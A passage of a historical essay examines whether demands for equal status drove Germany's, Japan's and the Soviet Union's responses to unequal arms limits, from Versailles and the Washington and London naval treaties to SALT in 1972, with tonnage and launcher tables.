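The proposed delay would have put Germany alone on probation, and a proud government might have refused it for that reason, so Hitler's exit doesn't prove that equality was a pretext. His later demands are better evidence. In March 1935 he announced conscription and an army of 36 divisions, when Versailles allowed ten. That army needed about half a million men, far more than the 200,000 each that Britain had proposed for Germany and France, which Germany had turned down. Yet Germany still complained of unequal treatment, protesting against "an attempt at a new discrimination" when the League Council condemned the announcement.

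### Thirty-five per cent of the British navy

Three months later Germany signed an openly unequal limit. In the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 18 June 1935 it accepted a fleet no larger than 35 per cent of the total tonnage of the British Commonwealth's navies. The two governments applied the ratio to each category of warship and called it permanent. For submarines, Germany had the right to match Britain's tonnage but agreed to stay within 45 per cent of it unless it gave notice. Samuel Hoare's *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935) called the arrangement "the proposal of the German Government".

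Germany's limit of 35 per cent of British tonnage was still a large improvement on Versailles, which had allowed it six battleships of 10,000 tons each, or 60,000 tons in total. If Britain had the full 525,000 tons allowed by the Washington treaty, 35 per cent would be 183,750 tons, about three times as much. Britain had somewhat less than the full amount by 1935, but Germany's allowance still nearly tripled.

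The ratio also matched the one the Washington treaty had given France, 1.75 tons of battleships for every 5 British tons, or 35 per cent. By proposing the same share, Germany accepted a lower place than Britain but claimed equality in battleships with France, which had resisted its demands at Geneva.

In its 1939 note ending the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, Germany said that it had "voluntarily" recognised the priority of British interests at sea, a decision it called unique among the great powers (World War II Database, *Memorandum from the German Government denouncing the Anglo-German Naval Agreement*). A government that cares about honour may find it easier to concede first place to a rival voluntarily than under compulsion.

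But the agreement also had practical benefits for Germany. It legalised a navy that Germany was already building, and it separated Britain from France two months after they had jointly condemned German rearmament. German shipyards could not fill the quota for years, and the surface fleet was still below 35 per cent when war began in 1939. Hitler also did not intend to respect the limit. Before the end of June 1935 he assured Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, that Germany would eventually build its fleet to full strength and use it against Britain, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Joachim von Ribbentrop after the Conclusion of the German-British Naval Treaty*. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that negotiation had reconciled Germany to having a smaller navy than Britain.

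### Humiliation or cover

Germany's secret rearmament before Hitler is the best evidence that its demand for equality was a cover then too. From the mid-1920s the army trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union, and it later trained tank crews near Kazan. By 1932 its planners were preparing a wartime field army of 21 divisions. The navy rearmed partly in the open. In 1928 it laid down the first "pocket battleship", whose designers used welding and other weight-saving methods to fit battleship-like striking power into a ship officially within the 10,000-ton limit. According to the US State Department's notes on the naval clauses, by 1935 Germany had been building a navy for several years "regardless of the treaty".

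This shows that the armed forces wanted more strength, but not that the demand for equality was insincere. Poland's peacetime army alone was more than twice the size of Germany's, so a government could want weapons for defence and also resent the treaty. Secret weapons could not satisfy that resentment, because it required a public change in the rules.

However, a public change was also the only way to rearm on a large scale, because Germany could hide a flying school but not 36 divisions. It needed foreign governments to release it from the limits or at least tolerate its breaking them, and the argument for equality made both more likely. Many people in Britain already thought the German complaint was fair.

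Foreign officials disagreed in private about what Germany wanted. On 23 September 1932, five days after the British government wrote publicly about pride and dignity, British foreign secretary John Simon told an American diplomat that he suspected Germany was more interested in justifying a renunciation of the Versailles clauses. US Secretary of State Henry Stimson concluded that the German claim had no legal foundation. But in November, League secretary general Eric Drummond was convinced that Germany sincerely wanted an early agreement with France.

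These were outsiders' guesses. German diplomats' statements to the Americans are not much better evidence, because the diplomats were trying to win American support. Hitler's assurance to Raeder is more revealing, since he was speaking to a subordinate who would have to build the ships, although he may also have wanted to console an admiral who had just received a permanent limit. But the assurance concerns Hitler's plans and is little evidence of what Brüning wanted three years earlier.

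Ward's theory suggests how humiliation under one government could have led to rearmament under the next. If foreign rebuffs discredit moderates, the powers made a serious mistake by waiting until December 1932 to grant Germany equality in principle. In April, Brüning could have presented it as his success. The dates fit this theory, but they also fit other explanations. In July 1932 Germany's creditors agreed to end almost all of its reparations, which removed another major grievance, yet three weeks later the Nazis won 37 per cent of the vote, their best result up to then. About six million Germans were unemployed. Domestic disasters that discredit a country's leaders, which Oh emphasizes, explain the Nazi vote at least as well as insults over arms do.

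Comparing 1919 with 1935 does not show that Germany objected to having limits imposed on it rather than to their being unequal, because too much else had changed. The permitted battleship tonnage had roughly tripled, the comparison was now with Britain at sea instead of France on land, and Germany had a ruler who expected to break the agreement. One country's history cannot separate these causes. It does show that a promise of equality brought Germany back to negotiations in 1932 without any change in its arms limits, and that an offer of equal home armies after a delay failed to keep it there ten months later. Whether the same offer would have satisfied Brüning is unknown, because nobody made it while he was in office.

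## Japan's acceptance and later rejection of a smaller navy, 1921 to 1936

Unlike Germany in 1919, Japan took part in negotiating the limits on its armed forces. The terms it rejected in 1934 were, if anything, better than those it had accepted in 1922, so worse terms do not explain the reversal. Historians and political scientists have proposed racial insult, economic collapse and the political power of the Japanese armed forces as explanations.

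### Where seventy per cent came from

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921 by naming ships to scrap, including many of his own country's. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, the American list included thirteen battleships and battlecruisers under construction and two already launched. Hughes proposed limiting battleships and battlecruisers, which the treaty calls capital ships, in the ratio 5:5:3 for the United States, Britain and Japan. The treaty text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), applied the same ratio to aircraft carriers, with 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan. It did not limit the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers or submarines.

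The Japanese navy's demand for seventy per cent of American naval strength came from a rule of thumb about battle. Oh explains that its planners assumed a fleet attacking Japan would need to be at least fifty per cent stronger than the defending fleet. By that rule, Japan needed more than 67 per cent of American strength to keep the United States below the required advantage. At seventy per cent, the American fleet would be 1.43 times as strong as Japan's, less than an attacker needed, but at the American figure of sixty per cent it would be 1.67 times as strong, which was more than enough.

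Seventy per cent of 525,000 tons is 367,500, only 52,500 more than Japan received. The difference equals one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed. The seventy per cent figure was a rule of thumb, and it cannot really show that so few ships would decide a war. But the navy did not invent it in response to a slight. In late June 1921, before the American invitation arrived and months before Hughes spoke, a naval committee declared that Japan "absolutely requires" seventy per cent or more.

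### Why Kato Tomosaburo accepted sixty

Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister and head of the Japanese delegation, knew that Japan could not pay for a naval arms race. Japan had decided to build eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, and in 1920 armaments took up 47.8 per cent of government spending. In December 1921 he said that only the United States could lend Japan money, and that Japan was already struggling to complete its own programme, even without responding to American expansion. By 1930 armaments had fallen to 28.4 per cent of government spending.

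He also had to assume that the United States would use its industrial lead, which was not certain. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, President Warren Harding planned to tell any government that refused his terms, "God damn you, it's a race!" But Senator William Borah was trying to cut the navy's budget, and later in the decade Congress authorised eight large cruisers and paid for two. Without a treaty, Japan might have kept more than sixty per cent for some years because American politicians didn't want to spend, but a Japanese minister could hardly have relied on that.

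Hughes had little reason to offer more. American codebreakers were reading Japanese cables during the conference, and the cables confirmed press reports about what Japan would require in exchange for accepting sixty per cent. This advantage strongly influenced the final figure, so the figure is a poor guide to how highly the Americans regarded Japan.

Tokyo needed a limit on bases, and Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases on most Pacific islands. The United States could not strengthen its bases in the Philippines, Guam or the Aleutians, but it could still fortify Hawaii. Britain accepted the freeze for Hong Kong and for its islands east of 110°E, which left it free to build at Singapore. Japan accepted it for Formosa, the Ryukyus, the Kuriles and some other islands, but not for its main islands.

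An American fleet without forward bases would arrive in Japanese waters short of fuel and repairs. Suppose it lost a fraction x of its strength as a result. Its advantage over a sixty per cent Japanese fleet would be 1.67 × (1 − x), which falls to the critical 1.5 when x is 10 per cent. If x were 14 per cent, a sixty per cent fleet would protect Japan as well as a seventy per cent fleet would against an American fleet at full strength. Japanese planners may already have allowed for some of this loss in their fifty per cent rule, but the freeze prevented the Americans from reducing it by building bases. Retired American officers complained that the freeze crippled their navy's ability to defend the Philippines.

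The other consideration was Japan's standing among the powers. In its instructions, the government wrote of wiping out "the stigma of a militaristic and aggressive nation" and escaping diplomatic isolation. The delegates reported that the Americans were surprisingly friendly, took care not to hurt Japanese honour, and respected Japan's position as far as they could. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which Hughes had wanted to scrap.

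The ratio was one part of a larger settlement. Japan and Britain gave up their alliance in return for a four-power agreement with the United States and France, and nine states signed a treaty on China. Capistrano (2022) argues in *Far Eastern questions* that none of these treaties could have emerged without the others. Japanese nationalists objected to the package at least as much as to the limits on ships. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) states that Japan welcomed naval limits in themselves because armaments were expensive, but that its militarist press called the invitation a "calamity" because the Americans had tied those limits to policy in the Far East.

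All these considerations favoured signing, so we cannot tell from Japan's signature how much each one counted. But Kato Tomosaburo ranked his reasons. He conceded that the case for seventy per cent was "quite proper if viewed only from the standpoint of naval defense", but argued that national security depended more on Japan's international position and on cooperation with the United States and Britain. He therefore valued Japan's international standing partly as a means to security.

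### Kato Kanji and the ratio as dishonour

Navy Minister Kato Tomosaburo was conceding the case made by Vice Admiral Kato Kanji, who was no relation. Kato Kanji called the American proposal "outrageous" and thought it would deprive Japan's navy of supremacy in East Asia. When Japan accepted a fleet sixty per cent the size of America's, he swore that "war with America starts today!" He believed a sovereign state had a right to as large a navy as any other, so he considered even seventy per cent a great concession.

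He was making two arguments. The battle arithmetic explains his demand for seventy per cent much better than honour does, because that ratio would still leave Japan with a smaller navy than its rival. His belief in a right to equality explains why he would not accept less, since he thought Japan had already given up thirty percentage points before the bargaining began.

His view was in the minority in 1922. Kato Tomosaburo had enormous prestige in the navy and had secured the approval of its senior officers, including Togo Heihachiro, the victor over Russia in 1905. But he died in 1923, and the historian Sadao Asada considers him the navy's last effective leader, according to a review from The Japan Society. After his death the Naval General Staff, which planned for war and wanted a large fleet, began to fight the Navy Ministry, which wanted to keep to the treaty. In *The Revolt against the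 Washington Treaty*, Asada (1993) found from Japanese naval records that opposition to arms limitation grew throughout the decade, particularly on the General Staff.

The ministry's side still prevailed for several years. In 1927 the three naval powers met at Geneva to extend the limits to smaller ships. Before the talks an American admiral, Hilary Jones, threatened Japan with an arms race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth" if it did not accept sixty per cent again. Osumi Mineo, the navy vice minister and an ally of Kato Kanji, insisted on seventy, but Japan's chief delegates regarded that figure as "a mere criterion for negotiations", and the vice chief of the General Staff thought sixty would be enough. The conference failed because the British and Americans could not agree about cruisers. In September 1928 most of the navy's own research committee on arms limitation concluded in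 a report that the Washington system had benefited Japan.

### The London treaty, class by class

The powers tried again in London in January 1930. Senator David Reed and Tsuneo Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador to Britain, worked out the compromise between the American and Japanese positions. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* gives the resulting limits, in tons, for the end of 1936.

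| Class | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as share of US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers (guns above 6.1 inches) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | 60.2% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70.0% |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70.3% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.75% |

The overall share missed the navy's target by 1,290 tons, less than the weight of a typical destroyer and too little to decide a war. The shortfall in heavy cruisers mattered more, because admirals in both countries considered these ships essential in battle. Seventy per cent of the American figure would have been 126,000 tons, and Japan was 17,600 tons short of that, or nearly two ships.

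A delay in American building softened the 60 per cent limit on Japan's heavy cruisers. The United States was to complete fifteen heavy cruisers, totalling 150,000 tons, by 1935, which put Japan at 72 per cent of the American tonnage. The sixteenth American ship could not enter service before 1936, the seventeenth before 1937 or the eighteenth before 1938. Japan would therefore still have had about 68 per cent when the treaty expired at the end of 1936, and its ratio would not have fallen to 60 per cent until 1938 at the earliest. The parties were also to hold a new conference in 1935, and nothing in the treaty would prejudice the position any of them took there.

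Submarines were the only class with equal limits, but the Japanese navy did not welcome this equality. It had asked for about 78,000 tons, roughly what it already had, because it wanted submarines to wear down an American fleet crossing the Pacific. Officers who cared only about rank should have been pleased with the equal limit.

The London treaty extended the halt in building capital ships to 1936 and required more scrapping. It left the United States and Britain with fifteen capital ships each and Japan with nine, a ratio of exactly 5:5:3.

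Kato Kanji, by now chief of the Naval General Staff, opposed the compromise and said that honour as well as safety required a clear seventy per cent in cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi answered that refusal would start an arms race that Japan could not win. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, hinted that Britain and the United States might sign without Japan, which would threaten both Japan's security and its place among the leading powers. Hamaguchi went to Emperor Hirohito, who told him to make "every effort" to conclude a treaty. Japan signed on 22 April.

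When the negotiators came home on 19 June 1930, a crowd at Tokyo Station welcomed them as heroes with shouts of "Banzai". The press was also favourable and treated the navy's complaints as special pleading. Evidently the Japanese public could cheer an unequal limit six years after the United States had barred Japanese immigrants.

### From a constitutional dispute to murder

Opponents of the treaty soon found a constitutional argument that was better than their objection over seventeen thousand tons of cruisers. Article 11 of the 1889 constitution gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to fix their size in peacetime. Hamaguchi's cabinet considered the size of the fleet a matter of policy and budgets, on which ministers advised the emperor. The Naval General Staff replied that the size of the fleet determined its war plans, and that the government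 had violated the right of supreme command by signing over the chief of staff's objections.

The Seiyukai, the main opposition party, had just lost an election, and its leader, Inukai Tsuyoshi, was among those who pressed the charge in parliament. The accusation was strange, since the emperor himself had asked for a treaty, but it turned a dispute over tonnage into one over loyalty. The Seiyukai had no reputation for wanting war with the United States, and its own motive was probably to bring down the government.

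Hamaguchi won the fight for ratification in the Privy Council, the body that advised the emperor on treaties, with help from the last surviving elder statesman and the emperor. Six weeks later, in November 1930, a young ultranationalist shot him at Tokyo Station. Hamaguchi died the following August.

By then the Depression had ruined much of the countryside, and Hamaguchi's party had made this worse by returning to the gold standard in January 1930 and cutting spending. In September 1931 the army began conquering Manchuria without the cabinet's approval. Early in 1932 an ultranationalist society killed Inoue Junnosuke, the finance minister behind the gold policy. On 15 May young naval officers and army cadets murdered Inukai, who had become prime minister five months earlier. The courts gave the killers light sentences, and much of the public saw them as heroes.

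The murder shifted the balance of power inside the navy. Takahashi Sankichi, vice chief of the General Staff and a confidant of Kato Kanji, argued that the navy had to placate its angry young officers, and used this argument to take powers from the ministry. In 1933 and 1934 Osumi, now navy minister, forced out the moderate senior officers, who might have explained to a cabinet, with professional authority, that Japan was better off inside the treaty.

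The navy's leaders had also lost some of their freedom to compromise. The chapter *Return to great power competition* finds that the navy lost control of the public debate after the London conference and the seizure of Manchuria, then tried to regain it from mid-1933. That year Osumi told an American reporter that Japan would demand a change in the ratios at the next conference. He had helped persuade the public that the ratios were intolerable, so he could not easily have accepted them.

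Japan also had a military reason for impatience, since the ratio became much less attractive once the United States began to use more of its share. For years the Americans had built well below their limits while Japan stayed close to its own, so the real gap between the fleets was narrower than five to three and Japan could tolerate the ratio. Then President Franklin Roosevelt ordered new cruisers soon after taking office, and in 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships and a thousand aircraft.

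### A common upper limit, then withdrawal

In October 1934, at preliminary talks in London, Japan demanded a "common upper limit", a single ceiling for the three largest navies. The Americans and British wondered whether Japan might accept formal equality and agree to build below the ceiling. Matsudaira, who had negotiated the compromise of 1930, ruled this out on 24 October. He said that any promise to build less than the maximum would be "a disguised continuance of the ratio system" and that the Japanese people would see it as permanent inferiority.

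His answer suggests that softer wording may not make an unequal limit acceptable. If the wording has to be public and everyone can work out the resulting fleet sizes, the lower rank is still visible. But a navy that only wanted more ships would also have refused, so his answer does not show that rank was the real obstacle.

Hirosi Saito, the ambassador in Washington, went further in December. According to a press report on Papers Past, he said that Japan would discard half its navy if the three powers accepted a common maximum. Applied to the capital ship quotas, this would have cut Japan's tonnage by half, from 315,000 to 157,500, and the United States' by seventy per cent, from 525,000 to the same figure. Japan would have gained militarily as well as achieving equality, because an American fleet would no longer have had an advantage in Japanese waters. Saito could be fairly sure that nobody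 would accept, as Germany could when it offered to keep the Versailles limits if France adopted them.

The Privy Council took up the termination notice on 19 December 1934, the date of a resolution in the Japan Center for Asian Historical Records' *Abolition notification of the Naval arms limitation treaty* (1934). Ambassador Saito delivered the notice ten days later. Its text, in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), cites the relevant article but gives no reason. Saito explained in an accompanying message, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted to end the ratio system and to abolish or strictly limit "aggressive war vessels". Japan had asked the other powers to give notice jointly so that it would not have to act alone, but they had declined. He added that Japan did not intend to enlarge its navy.

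That last assurance was false. In October the Naval General Staff had asked its designers for battleships with 18-inch guns, when the treaty allowed nothing above 16 inches and 35,000 tons. These became the *Yamato* class, at about 64,000 tons each. American battleships had to fit through the Panama Canal, so the planners expected the United States to have trouble building anything comparable. The treaty's cap on the size of each ship, though formally equal, therefore hindered the navy as much as the ratio did. An officer who believed in this plan could rationally prefer a race to the treaty, even if Japan built far fewer ships. But Japanese diplomats and generals warned at the time against provoking a race.

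Hull (1934), in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, answered that every nation was entitled to equal security, but that this differed from equal armaments because nations had different defensive needs. The distinction was reasonable, since the United States had two oceans to defend, but it also suited the United States as the state with the higher limit.

Japan gave notice of its withdrawal on 29 December 1934 and walked out of the second London conference on 15 January 1936. The Washington and London limits bound it until 31 December 1936. Some histories wrongly date the withdrawal to 1935, when none of these events happened.

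### Insults that came too early

In November 1934, while the London talks were going badly, Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, suggested to Matsudaira that Japanese hostility to the ratio rested on a misunderstanding. Matsudaira replied that it came from resentment of the American Immigration Act of 1924, which the Japanese took as a deliberate effort to brand them as an inferior race. He said they saw the same judgement in the naval ratio. When Roosevelt heard of this, he dismissed the references to the act as "nothing more or less than a smoke screen".

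Japan's resentment was real. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Japan asked for a racial equality clause in the covenant of the League of Nations. Australia opposed the clause because it feared Japanese immigration, Britain also opposed it, and President Woodrow Wilson blocked it by requiring a unanimous vote. Makino Nobuaki, a Japanese delegate, warned the conference that pride was "one of the most forceful and sometimes uncontrollable causes of human action".

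The 1924 immigration act is an even clearer case of injury to status. Under an informal agreement of 1908, Japan had itself restricted emigration to the United States so that Congress would not have to ban it. The act replaced this voluntary restraint with an open exclusion. The quota formula used for European countries would have admitted only about 150 Japanese a year. Although the practical stakes were tiny, protests broke out all over Japan.

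Matsudaira's record nevertheless gives Roosevelt's suspicion some support. He had negotiated an unequal ratio in 1930, six years after the act. But he may have believed what he said about public feeling in 1934, and had less freedom to ignore it than in 1930. Roosevelt did not want to ask Congress to repeal the act, and calling the grievance a smoke screen spared him from considering it.

Oh objects to Ward and Mukherjee that Japan signed at Washington after the rebuff of 1919 and at London after the rebuff of 1924. The objection is good, but the terms of the Washington treaty weaken it a little. Under Article XXIII, no country's notice of withdrawal could take effect before the end of 1936. Japan therefore could not lawfully have left in 1924, and it gave notice in December 1934, two days before the deadline for leaving at the end of 1936. Its membership through the 1920s is therefore not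 evidence that it was content. Its decision at London in 1930 is much better evidence, because Japan was free to refuse any limit on cruisers, destroyers and submarines and chose to accept one.

Ward can reply that insults accumulate, and some evidence fits this. Kato Kanji cited the Immigration Act of 1924 as proof that timid diplomacy had failed. But hardliners were making the argument before the Act, and the national defence policy of February 1923 already described American racial prejudice as deep-rooted and conflict as hard to avoid. Ward also concedes that the Depression and the invasion of Manchuria had causes largely unrelated to status. Given those two events, it is hard to see how much the insults add to the explanation, since they gave the hardliners an argument that had failed to prevail for a decade.

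Oh's account suggests that Japan left the League of Nations partly to avoid being expelled. Japanese leaders firmly decided to leave only when their army invaded the Chinese province of Rehe in February 1933 and they expected sanctions and probable expulsion. Here too, the timing is a problem for Ward, who treats the exit as the clearest case of anger at a closed club.

Mukherjee's explanation of 1922 fits the evidence better than his explanation of what followed. Carnegie India's *Rising Powers and the International Order* (2022), which summarises a discussion of his book, emphasises that the United States offered to scrap far more tonnage than Japan, and that this display of fairness encouraged Japan to cooperate. The Japanese delegates' reports of American courtesy also support this explanation. But Mukherjee considers the naval order after 1924 both closed and unfair, so by his reasoning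 Japan should have challenged it. Instead, Japan compromised at Geneva and London.

Mukherjee points to the Japanese navy's investment in better ships and in types that the treaty did not limit, but any navy with a quota on battleships would do that, even one content with its rank. The American navy responded to the treaty with modernised battleships, longer-range submarines and more carrier aviation. Mukherjee's evidence of wounded identity in 1924 comes mostly from newspapers, scholars and a member of parliament. Policymakers behaved differently. Shidehara Kijuro, who became foreign minister that year, thought that pressing the case would only inflame opinion in both countries, and let the protests drop.

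### The Depression and the navy's veto

Oh blames the Depression for destroying the elite consensus behind naval restraint. The statements of 1921, 1927 and 1930 are good evidence that this consensus existed, because they predate its collapse. They also show that Japan's leaders chose the broader idea of security even though others argued clearly for an alternative. "Consensus" may be too strong a word, because the Navy General Staff was in open revolt by 1930, but the treaty's supporters kept winning.

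The Depression could also explain when Japan turned against naval limits, but earlier crises had not changed its naval policy. These included a stock market crash in 1920, bank failures in 1922, an earthquake that destroyed much of Tokyo in 1923 and a banking panic in 1927. Oh's answer, that the crisis of 1930 and 1931 was far more severe, is plausible, but nobody could have said in advance how severe a crisis had to be to change the policy.

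The Depression could also have ended the treaty without any change in ideas about status. In 1921 Japan had needed foreign loans and lower spending, and the treaty helped with both. In December 1931 Japan left the gold standard, and the government soon found that borrowing and spending revived the economy. Building warships now created jobs, so one of Kato Tomosaburo's best reasons for accepting sixty per cent had disappeared.

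In *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System*, Fatton (2017) argues that leaving was strategically rational for the navy as an institution, because by the mid-1930s arms control endangered the security it was responsible for. The navy had a duty to say so, and the government had to weigh that advice against diplomacy. In Fatton's account, the navy's view became the government's because the government failed to do this, owing to faults in civil-military relations that went back to the early Meiji era, the decades after 1868.

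This is a modern version of an older explanation. Young (2024) recounts in *The Breakdown in Democracy in 1930s Japan* that the Tokyo war crimes trial shaped an early view that deformed political institutions had left Japan open to a military seizure of power. Timing is again a problem, because the constitution was the same in 1922, when an admiral had enough prestige to overrule the General Staff, and in 1930, when a prime minister did so with the emperor's support. A permanent fault can explain why Japan was vulnerable, but it can't by itself explain why Japan rejected the naval limits in 1934.

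Murders and a purge helped the treaties' opponents win. In 1930 Hamaguchi could defeat Kato Kanji because he had the support of the emperor, the press, a parliamentary majority and much of the navy's leadership. By 1934 Hamaguchi had died of wounds from an assassination attempt, another prime minister had been killed in his residence, party cabinets had ended, and Osumi had retired the admirals who supported the treaties. Fear for their lives is enough to explain why ministers stopped arguing with the navy, whatever they thought about Japan's rank.

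Concern for status is easiest to find among the officers and the public who applied this pressure. The killers of 15 May had many grievances, including the London treaty, rural poverty and corrupt politicians. The admirals who gained from the killing wanted equality, but they also wanted a bigger budget and a class of battleship that the treaty forbade. Nobody tested which of these they wanted most, because the Americans and British never offered equality and never again offered seventy per cent.

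## Soviet demands for equality with the United States in the SALT talks

Unlike Japan in 1934, the Soviet Union was offered equal numbers. In April 1970, at the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), American negotiators proposed that each side keep at most 1,710 missile launchers, counting land silos and submarine tubes. The Soviet delegation rejected this, arguing that equal numbers would leave the Soviet Union less safe than the United States.

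### Waiting for parity

When the Soviet Union had few nuclear weapons, it showed little interest in limiting them on American terms. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control atomic energy, carry out inspections and impose sanctions that no state could veto. Andrei Gromyko, then the Soviet delegate at the United Nations, proposed instead a convention that would ban atomic weapons at once and leave inspection for later. The ban formally treated both countries equally, but only the United States had atomic weapons at the time.

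Pilat (1988), in *Arms Control and Soviet Grand Strategy*, argues that nuclear inferiority compelled Moscow to reject American arms control plans. The plans would have made that inferiority permanent and left the Soviet Union a mere "Eurasian regional power", a phrase that implies a loss of both strength and rank. Moscow signed some treaties while it was behind, such as the partial test ban of 1963, but none of them limited the two countries' missiles.

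Morriss (1990), in *Russia, the Soviet Union and Arms Control 1899-1987*, compared six possible motives for Russian and Soviet policy, including propaganda, fear of nuclear war and the threat from China. He concluded that Soviet leaders reached serious agreements only at parity, and that when they were behind, they negotiated but kept building weapons. He found that the most persistent reason to seek an agreement was the need to free resources for the civilian economy.

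The Soviets built up their nuclear forces quickly after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American pressure forced them to withdraw their missiles from Cuba. The CIA estimated that they then tripled their spending on strategic nuclear weapons, which are meant to strike the enemy's homeland. By early 1970 the CIA's director thought that the Soviet Union had "substantially achieved" equality. According to *The New Balance in Asia*, awareness of parity made Moscow more interested in the SALT talks, which opened in Helsinki in November 1969.

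Soviet priorities changed as the arsenal grew. At first Moscow wanted to limit offensive weapons, in which the United States had a huge advantage, according to a 2024 study from the Russian think tank PIR Center. In December 1970 Moscow formally proposed limiting missile defences before offensive weapons, according to *Nixon and Arms Control* (University of Virginia Press). By then the Soviet Union had more land-based missiles than the United States and was still adding to them, while the Americans led in missile defence. A wish to restrain whatever the United States did better explains this change, whereas concern for rank does not.

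### Equality and equal security

In November 1968 the CIA predicted that in the SALT talks the Soviets would want "their right to equality in strategic forces acknowledged in principle", which Washington took to mean similar numbers of intercontinental weapons. *Elusive Equality* (Vigil, 2014) shows that this prediction left the American delegation badly prepared. Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet side, asked for "equal security". He said an agreement had to cover every nuclear weapon that could hit the other country, regardless of its range or what its owner called it. Soviet officials later made "equality and equal security" their standard formula.

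Semenov's definition added many weapons to the American side. Soviet analysts counted at least 750 American nuclear-capable aircraft that could reach Soviet territory from Europe, Asia and carriers. American missile submarines also used bases in Scotland and Spain, which shortened their journeys. Britain and France had about 375 launchers and aircraft, and Gromyko later asked reporters whether a British missile in flight would carry the label "I am English". The definition excluded the Soviet Union's roughly 650 medium-range missiles because they could hit America's allies but not the United States itself.

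China gave Moscow another reason to want more weapons than the United States. China had tested a nuclear bomb in 1964 and fought Soviet troops on the border in 1969. According to Oyos, the Soviets cited Chinese forces along with British and French ones to justify a larger arsenal. Chinese forces fell outside Semenov's definition because China was not a US ally, but Soviet generals still had to plan for war with either country.

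Many Americans thought that the argument was a bargaining trick. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, an adviser on the National Security Council staff, called the Soviet version of equal security "a fraud", and Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, wrote that his delegation never decided how serious the argument was. A PIR Center study (2025) also concludes that Moscow probably used the British and French forces as leverage. But two Soviet arms control experts, Nikolay Detinov and Aleksandr Savel'yev, later insisted that the Soviet leadership had been unanimous and sincere.

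Better evidence of Soviet worry about American tactical and carrier aircraft comes from before the talks. In 1966 a secret Soviet defence ministry publication described these aircraft as the "basic means" of a nuclear offensive. Its author was writing for other officers, not for American negotiators, though he may have been defending a budget. The worry predated the negotiation, as did the Japanese navy's demand for seventy per cent.

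In the SALT talks, the Soviet delegates kept mentioning Cuba. The United States had risked war in 1962 to remove Soviet missiles near its coast, yet it expected Moscow to live with American weapons close to Soviet borders. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, thought this double standard pained the Soviets. Their complaint resembled the German demand for equality of rights, but it also concerned weapons that could reach Soviet cities.

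The American offer of April 1970 included a common ceiling, but it is an imperfect test of what Moscow wanted because its other terms favored the United States. One version left long-range bombers unlimited, and the other froze them at existing levels, 516 American to 195 Soviet. Both would have frozen Soviet medium-range missiles, which were not strategic weapons by the Americans' own definition. Semenov objected mainly that neither version limited American forward-based aircraft. He proposed that the United States withdraw or destroy them, and he refused to discuss numbers until the two sides had agreed on principles. A government that mainly wanted public recognition as an equal could have accepted the common ceiling and argued about the rest, but the Soviet Union kept building.

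### What the Interim Agreement allowed

On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty gave both countries the same right to two missile defence sites with 100 launchers each. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years at unequal levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *Interim Agreement* (1972) reproduces the text, including the submarine limits.

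| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based missile launchers | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers in 1972, including those under construction | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine launchers allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |

The agreement forbade either side to start building new fixed launchers for land-based missiles after 1 July 1972, but gave no totals for them. Oyos puts the Soviet figure at 1,608. To reach the higher submarine limits, each country had to retire one older launcher for every new one. If they retired only old land-based launchers, the totals stayed at 1,710 for the United States and about 2,358 for the Soviet Union. Both could modernise their missiles but could not convert silos for light missiles into silos for heavy ones. Each side would check compliance with its own satellites and could withdraw on six months'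 notice.

The agreement did not cover bombers, mobile land-based missiles, the forward-based aircraft, the British and French forces, or the number of warheads on each missile. The last omission favoured the United States, which had begun fitting missiles with several warheads that could hit separate targets. Although it had fewer launchers than the Soviet Union, it had roughly twice as many warheads. The negotiators intended the agreement only as a "holding action" while they worked on a fuller treaty (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

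Which country was ahead depended on which weapons one counted. The next table starts with the 1972 launcher totals, then adds other weapons using counts from around 1970 and the Soviet estimate for forward-based aircraft, so the sums are approximate.

| Weapons counted | United States and allies | Soviet Union | American side as share of Soviet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,358 | 73% |
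| Also long-range bombers | 2,226 | 2,553 | 87% |
| Also forward-based American aircraft | 2,976 | 2,553 | 117% |
| Also British and French forces | 3,351 | 2,553 | 131% |

An American senator could read the first row as a defeat, and Congress soon passed the Jackson amendment, asking for equal levels in any later treaty. But a Soviet general could conclude from the last row that his country was still behind.

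On 17 May Semenov stated that the Soviet Union would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines for the United States and its NATO allies together, and claimed the right to build more if the allies exceeded their share. He said the higher Soviet limit "only partially compensates" for the advantage that foreign bases gave American submarines. Smith rejected this reasoning, and both men repeated their positions on the day of signing. Semenov's statement did not bind the Americans, but it gave Moscow a claim to press in the next round and let it argue that even a larger number of submarines left it short of equality.

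### What recognition was worth

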